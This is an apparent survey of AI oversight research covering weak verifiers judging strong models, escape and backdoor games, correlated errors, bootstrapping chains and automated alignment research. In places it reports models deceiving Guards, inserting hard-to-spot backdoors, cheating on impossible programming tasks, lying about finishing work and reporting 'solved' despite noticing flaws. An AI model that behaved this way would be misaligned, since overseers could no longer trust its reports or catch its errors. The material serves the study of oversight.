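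The slopes of the fitted lines differed between games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, they improved in both roles, but faster as Guards. Backdoor Code is the worrying case because models improved faster as Houdinis. However, stronger Houdinis did better only because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors from strong models were no harder to notice than those from weak models.

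These games leave out much of what makes oversight hard. The Houdinis deceived because they were instructed to, and none had been trained against a Guard. The backdoors were often obvious to people, whereas a real attack can be spread over several files. In Wargames the AI only described its escape, and the result depended on the narrator's imagination. The same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the stories. The debaters always opposed each other, but advanced models might cooperate to fool the judge.

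### Weak verifiers on strong producers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the gap more directly in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models solve over 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge samples of each other's solutions without an answer key.

Problem difficulty mainly affected false rejections. Verifiers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the producer's, so when they got a hard problem wrong, they rejected correct solutions. On hard problems, 39% of false rejections contained a mistake of this kind. Verifiers were not consistently better or worse at catching wrong solutions as problems got harder.

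The producer's strength mainly affected false acceptances. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make visible slips, while a strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. Both Qwen models come from Alibaba, so their similarity may have contributed to the low rejection rate, but nearly every verifier showed the same pattern.

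A verifier that rejects only 17% of wrong answers helps the overseer very little. If the producer is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts every right answer, 83% of the accepted answers are right, barely more than the 80% without the check.

A better verifier helped on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, however good the verifier was at solving problems. When the producer was strong, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved results little more than using a model with 7 billion parameters, and neither added more than about 10 percentage points.

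Checking helped weaker producers more. On one group of mathematics problems, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 10.3 points below the 27-billion-parameter version, but only 2.5 points below after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. When two producers perform about equally well after checking, an overseer may prefer the weaker one because the verifier can catch more of its mistakes.

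Researchers had already tried to help weak judges by changing what the judges see. A well-known example is Zachary Kenton and others' 2024 paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Zhang and colleagues list it as one of three experiments in which judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. Its successors include Engels and colleagues' Debate game, which follows its design, and Kenton's 2026 experiment with trained critics.

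### A verifier as strong as the producer

An overseer can avoid the gap by using a verifier as capable as the producer. This takes more computing power and requires trusting a second system that the overseer cannot easily check. If the producer is the best model available, the only equally capable verifier may be the same model or a closely related one, which is likely to make the same mistakes.

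*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared choices of verifier using 37 models and nine sets of problems. It measured how much more accurate the answers a verifier accepted were than the producer's answers overall. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families.

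The strongest models in the study, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. They had already done some checking while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

Lu and colleagues also found that the more a verifier's own solutions resembled the producer's, the more wrong answers it accepted. But part of the benefit of checking across model families may come from the mix of producers. When a strong model checks other families' solutions, many come from weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to catch.

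Judges also favour models that resemble them, even unrelated ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged the written answers of 39 others. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's got higher marks than their accuracy explained.

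Goel and colleagues measure similarity by comparing how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors are independent. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

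They applied this measure to 130 models and compared each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend in 349 models. If the trend continues, models from different companies will become less useful as checks on each other just as people come to depend on them more.

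Combining models also helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote does not show which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

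### Does another family help?

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, present a more hopeful result. Their verifier reads the producer's answer, and they measure how surprising it finds the words. For example, when Llama-3-8B confidently answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, Qwen2.5-7B gave that year a low probability. (The right answer is 1941.)

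On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the verifier assigned a lower probability to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time. The producer's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time. Verifiers much more accurate than the producer did no better than those only slightly more accurate, and pairs of models of similar size but from different families did best.

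On TriviaQA, a test in which models must supply the answer themselves, a stronger verifier did help. The corresponding figure was 78% when the verifier was much more accurate than the producer and 59% when their accuracy was similar. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a model similar in size to the producer may lack the same facts.

Models of the same size can differ in ability, though. In the best pair on the multiple-choice test, the producer answered 56% of the questions correctly and the verifier 72%. Every verifier was at least as accurate as its producer, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. The study suggests that a verifier need not always be much stronger than the producer, but does not show that a weaker one is enough.

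In November 2026 the same two researchers and a colleague reported that a different family may offer little protection against errors that both models miss. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

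p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, the average for pairs from one family in one of the tests, both accept 9.8%. At 0.26, the average for pairs from different families, both accept 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would help more, lowering the figure to 6.8%.

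The measured benefit was even smaller. In same-family pairs, both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% in mixed-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer would learn more by testing a particular pair than by looking at who made the models.

Testing a producer-verifier pair usually requires questions with known answers, and a judge model can replace only some of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and others that if a judge is no more capable than the model whose accuracy it is measuring, no statistical correction can reduce the number of known answers needed by more than half.

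Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that needs no known answers. The overseer shows both models two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if the overseer cannot tell which claim is false. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the test could prove only 2% to 11% false.

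### Letting each generation check the next

Another proposal, often called bootstrapping, is to keep the gap in ability between producer and verifier small at each step. People check a model slightly more capable than themselves, that model helps check a slightly better one, and so on. OpenAI's 2023 plan for aligning very capable AI was similar. The company aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which would help evaluate more capable systems.

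Engels and colleagues worked out when such a chain would help. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the Guard's chances of winning at each one. More steps make each gap smaller but add more chances to fail. Suppose the final Houdini's general rating is 800 points above the first Guard's, and each extra point of general rating adds one point in both roles. Their formula then gives these chances of success:

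| Guard's chance against an equally capable Houdini | One step | Best chain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% (one step) |
| 91% | 9% | 33% (four steps) |
| 99% | 50% | 88% (five steps) |

If Guards and Houdinis of equal ability are evenly matched, using a chain makes oversight less likely to succeed. Chains help only when guarding is the easier job, and only up to a certain number of steps. In the second row, a ten-step chain would succeed 23% of the time.

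Engels and colleagues used the lines fitted to their own games to estimate how often the best chain would succeed at a gap of 400 points. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

These estimates go beyond what the researchers tested. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was 400 points apart, and the researchers never ran a chain. Beating a model in a game also does not make that model trustworthy. A Guard that spots a backdoor has caught one bad program, but in a chain, the model that wrote the program would have to become an honest Guard for the next step.

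Small risks add up over many generations. If each generation has a 95% chance of being checked properly, the chance that all ten generations in a row are checked properly is only 60%. To raise that to 95%, each check would need to succeed 99.5% of the time. A missed flaw can also weaken later checks, because the flawed model then does the checking.

Evidence from outside the chain could slow this down. Suppose an independent audit catches 80% of the failures that each generation's check misses. The risk per generation then falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all ten generations are sound rises to 90%. But if the auditor shares the checker's blind spot for half of the failures it would otherwise catch, it catches only 40%, and the chance is 74%. The best audits therefore use methods such as an exact check or expert review of tasks with known answers, rather than another similar model.

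The consequences of an AI system's actions can also provide outside evidence. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, several weaker overseers restrained a stronger coding agent that was set up to cause harm. The oversight system became more cautious after each bad outcome, which kept the rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen limit. This approach works only if the harm becomes visible afterwards and is small enough to learn from.

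If a single failure would be permanent, even a fairly reliable method becomes risky with repeated use. Engels and colleagues describe this risk with a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of having avoided failure to drop to 50%. With a 10% risk of failure each year, the half-life is about six and a half years.

### Relying on generalisation instead

In weak-to-strong generalisation, developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor instead of trying to catch the model's mistakes. They hope the model will learn the task without copying the supervisor's errors. Collin Burns and others at OpenAI showed in 2023 that the strong model can end up more accurate than its supervisor.

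Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. The students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training, and their smaller supervisors averaged 79.2%. After training on the supervisors' labels, the students reached 82.5%, compared with 86.3% after training on correct labels. Students gained more when their mistakes had differed from their supervisor's, so similarity between models is a problem for this approach too.

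The supervisors were weaker only in that they were smaller. They had already been trained on each task, so they were more accurate than the students at the start. Oversight is harder when the model is already better at the task than its overseer.

The students also repeated some of their supervisors' mistakes. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right about 72% of the time. Goel and colleagues could measure this because they had the correct answers. An overseer without those answers would not know which of the student's answers were wrong.

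## Work without a quick test: research results and safety arguments

Researchers can count a student model's mistakes on a language task because they have the right answers, but nobody has the right answers for whether a research finding will hold up, whether a ten-year plan will work, or whether a new AI system is safe to release. Mistakes in such work can have very serious consequences.

Suppose an AI system reports that a new training method makes models more honest. An engineer can rerun the code and confirm the numbers, but will find it much harder to notice what the report leaves out, such as a fair comparison with an older method or the models on which the new method failed. Long-range plans lack fast feedback. A company that follows a bad ten-year plan finds out after spending the money, and its managers may still disagree about whether the plan was to blame. Safety arguments also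 lack fast feedback, and their omissions are hard to notice too. Experts also disagree about how much evidence would be enough. The most direct test would be to release the system and see whether it causes serious harm, but that is too dangerous.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that it has no clear criteria and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, but people do it well. Science has often recovered from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety assessments don't offer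 the same chance to recover, because a company that trusts an overoptimistic assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

### Having AI do the alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed having AI do much of this research. Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that people can build a system good enough to find better alignment techniques, and then evaluate what it produces, instead of solving the problem once and for all themselves. OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in 2023. The podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) describes a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The plan relies on evaluation being easier than generation, which Leike claims is true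 of alignment research too.

An early reply to *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that rewarding a system for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards it for proposals that fool the reviewer. Another critic illustrated the problem with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work, a promising proposal picked at random would have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of working.

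Defenders answered that the same count applies to proposals written by people, so it cannot show that AI proposals are worse. The critics' best response is that people don't pick at random. A researcher who is trying to be right chooses from a small part of the promising proposals, where a much larger share would work. A model trained only to win approval has no such restriction, so the count describes it better. One defender agreed that fooling a hurried reviewer is easier than doing good work, but expected good work to quickly become the easier option as reviews get longer and well-informed critics join in.

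Defenders also pointed out that if people cannot tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, they will not recognise a good human proposal either. Some critics agreed and thought this failure likely. One illustrated the difficulty of evaluation with AES, a widely used cipher, roughly guessing that designing it took about a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning which attacks a good cipher must withstand. Human proposals do have the advantage that their mistakes are usually honest. The argument resembles Wentworth and Christiano's disagreement about delegation, but a hidden defect here could do far more harm than one in a refrigerator.

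### Which research can people evaluate?

"Alignment research" covers very different kinds of work, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts it by how people evaluate it:

- **"Number go up" research** tries to improve a measurement, such as how often a model flatters its users.
- **Normal science** also requires judgement about which experiments to run and what they mean. People have a fairly good record of evaluating it, because they can test predictions and check the mathematics.
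- **Conceptual research** offers little to go on except thinking and arguing. Philosophers and forecasters work this way, and their disagreements can last for generations.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two. AI systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on oversight, which would help people evaluate conceptual work. But a safety argument is partly conceptual even if all its evidence comes from experiments, because someone has to combine the results into a judgement about risk.

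People also judge work by how someone produced it. Few readers could check a textbook on string theory, but they can find out whether respected physicists wrote it and were trying to get it right. Carlsmith notes that this kind of evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so more depends on checking the work itself.

A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* warns that work on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people try to change that. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities work by revenue, and can try again after a failure. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that human reviewers are not used to looking for. For example, an AI doing research might save a test for deception in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested.

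Recent work at Anthropic fits Carlsmith's first category. Anthropic had automated researchers look for ways to train a strong model under a weak supervisor, and scored them by how much of the performance gap between the supervisor and a correctly trained model they closed. Anthropic noted that this task, unlike most alignment research today, can be graded by its outcome. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers work on ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced these problems. The paper on this work, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

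But AI systems are already making the harder kind of decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's statement that people now make a single-digit percentage of the decisions about its research direction.

### Finding a planted flaw

AI systems must be able to spot a bad experiment if they are to help people evaluate research. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using experiment designs from well-regarded machine-learning papers. For each design, a model wrote a second version with one flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival or letting test data leak into training. A typical design was about 1,050 words long, and the edit changed only 2% of the text. Other models had to say which of the two designs was sounder.

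Each model judged all 1,858 pairs twice, in opposite orders, and got credit for a pair only if it chose the original both times. Guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, among the best results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 43%, although it was right about 66% of the time when each order counted separately. Anyone who uses a model to compare two proposals should therefore ask twice, swapping the order the second time.

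An overseer usually has one proposal and no sound version to compare it with. When the models rated each design separately from 0 to 100, none did better than Opus 5, which rated the original above the flawed version in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

When the models made mistakes, they had often identified the relevant issue but given it too little weight. Some chose the flawed design because it was more detailed, followed common practice or openly disclosed the step that made it flawed. Models did better on the harder pairs when they were told that one design contained a flaw and asked to find it.

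The scores understate the models' ability for two reasons. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for several models, and they estimate from human checks that only 86% of the pairs are valid, so a perfect judge might not score 100%. They still consider the scores an optimistic guide to real oversight, because a real proposal can have several interacting flaws, and some choices can be judged only by running the experiment.

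### AI reviewers at a conference

AAAI, a large conference for AI researchers, tried AI review on real submissions in 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which reviewed all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under a dollar per paper. The system examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft before finishing. It gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

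To measure what the system could catch, the team planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The table compares the system with a model that wrote a review from a single prompt.

| Where the error was | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluation of the method | 52% | 75% |
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
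| Significance and related work | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

The full system still missed more than a third of the planted errors, and it did worst on errors about whether the work mattered. In some cases, the stage that examined significance found the error but the final review left it out. The test counted only whether the system found the planted errors, so it did not measure how often the system objected to things that were fine.

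In a survey with 5,834 responses, respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors, but also thought them more likely to contain errors and to dwell on minor points. Of the reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised something a person would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. People chose whether to respond, so the results may not represent everyone involved.

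### Noticing a flaw and reporting success

A model can find a flaw and still give the overseer the wrong verdict. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. The problems in each pair differed by one fact, which made one of them impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads would lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version says a gauge shows that end 2.84 mm lower than before. Models had to finish by reporting "solved" or "cannot solve", with no warning that a problem might be flawed.

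Three recent models together failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they received. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the contradiction, answered a corrected problem and reported "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would see the warning, but a program that read only the status would not. Most of the 12 came from variations on the beam problem, where ignoring the gauge is a natural way to resolve the contradiction, so the rate may differ for other work.

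Yang and Wang then tested four models with the wording changed from "cannot solve" to "flawed", and asked them for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12. But some models did worse on the valid problems. Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30 impossible ones, up from nine, while the number of valid problems it solved fell from 24 to 19. Opus 5 was also inconsistent with the original wording. It had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three earlier runs, so a single test of a verifier may be a poor guide to how it will behave later.

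Models also falsely report success on tasks that involve more than a calculation. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples.

### Whole research projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI systems on complete research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agents' work. They knew an AI had produced it and might have favoured their own approach, but they had spent months on the same questions.

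Ordinary peer review would have been less reliable. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

The authors rejected both AI papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that an agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success. A second trial of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

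AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms while the agents were still working, but listed them among minor ones. The agents added caveats but kept their weak designs. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in any round of revision. Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether it could recognise poor research or would have rejected any paper, because neither agent wrote a good one.

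A task with a clear score makes exaggeration easier to catch. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The agents had not seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agent achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. The agents' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI could tell because it had measured the improvement itself, whereas someone with only the write-ups would have had to rely on the agents' claims.

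### What an overseer can do

An overseer can have someone else repeat a sample of the experiments. Experiments can also test ideas that nobody has tried yet. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites earlier studies in which model-written research ideas often looked convincing to experts but proved ineffective when people carried them out. It describes a system that can run hundreds of such ideas in parallel.

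How much a replication checks depends on what the second team can change. Kirgis's agents supplied a script that reproduced all their results, so rerunning it would have confirmed every number even though the papers deserved rejection. A team that collected fresh data might have exposed the hand-picked examples. The team would need to design its own experiment to find out whether the original one answered the question. Checking a small random sample of findings will probably miss a single wrong one, so the overseer should start with the findings that would change the decision.

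**Overseers can ask for predictions that can fail.** Jack Clark describes a test in which an AI agent studies a sample of unknown material using a few heating experiments and a simulator that may have the physics wrong. The agent must then predict a measurement it isn't allowed to make. Examiners can compare the prediction with the result, so good writing won't help the agent. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings.

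A prediction is useful evidence for a claim only if it would probably fail when the claim is false. Someone might predict that a new model will behave well in 1,000 safety tests. If an unsafe model could recognise the tests and behave well too, passing them would be very weak evidence that the model is safe. People can also safely test a model only where failure would do no great harm, so the tests don't show whether it will behave the same way when it has real power.

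Reviewers can split a claim into parts and have a specialist check each one separately. A safety argument, for example, might depend on whether the tests were fair, whether the model could have cheated and whether an experiment on a smaller model applies to a larger one. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that some parts will still need difficult judgements, and that someone must combine the answers.

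That last step can go badly wrong even if every part is sound. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, all ten would mislead only about six times in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes them all misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to handle such connections between studies. An overseer could ask an AI system to pick a few key studies, which would make the connections easier to see, but would then have to trust the system's choice. Splitting also cannot reveal a part that nobody listed. For each part, the overseer can at least ask what else would have to be true, and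 give that question to someone who did not write the argument.

An overseer who cannot check a claim can decline to rely on it, treating it as a suggestion and acting only where a mistake would be visible and reversible. A company might try a ten-year plan in one branch, or use a new AI system only for work that people can inspect. This avoids the harm of believing a false claim but gives up the benefit of a true one, and the overseer never learns whether the claim was true. Carlsmith worries about losing that benefit in alignment research. If AI systems speed up the development of more powerful AI while safety work depends on slow and scarce human researchers, there may not be enough time for the safety work.

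Rejecting a safety argument also has to change what the overseer does. Bowkis and colleagues count one person's judgement as a safety assessment, even if it is unwritten. A company that rejects a written safety argument as unconvincing but releases the system anyway is therefore still relying on an assessment, but one that a reviewer can't check because it isn't written down.
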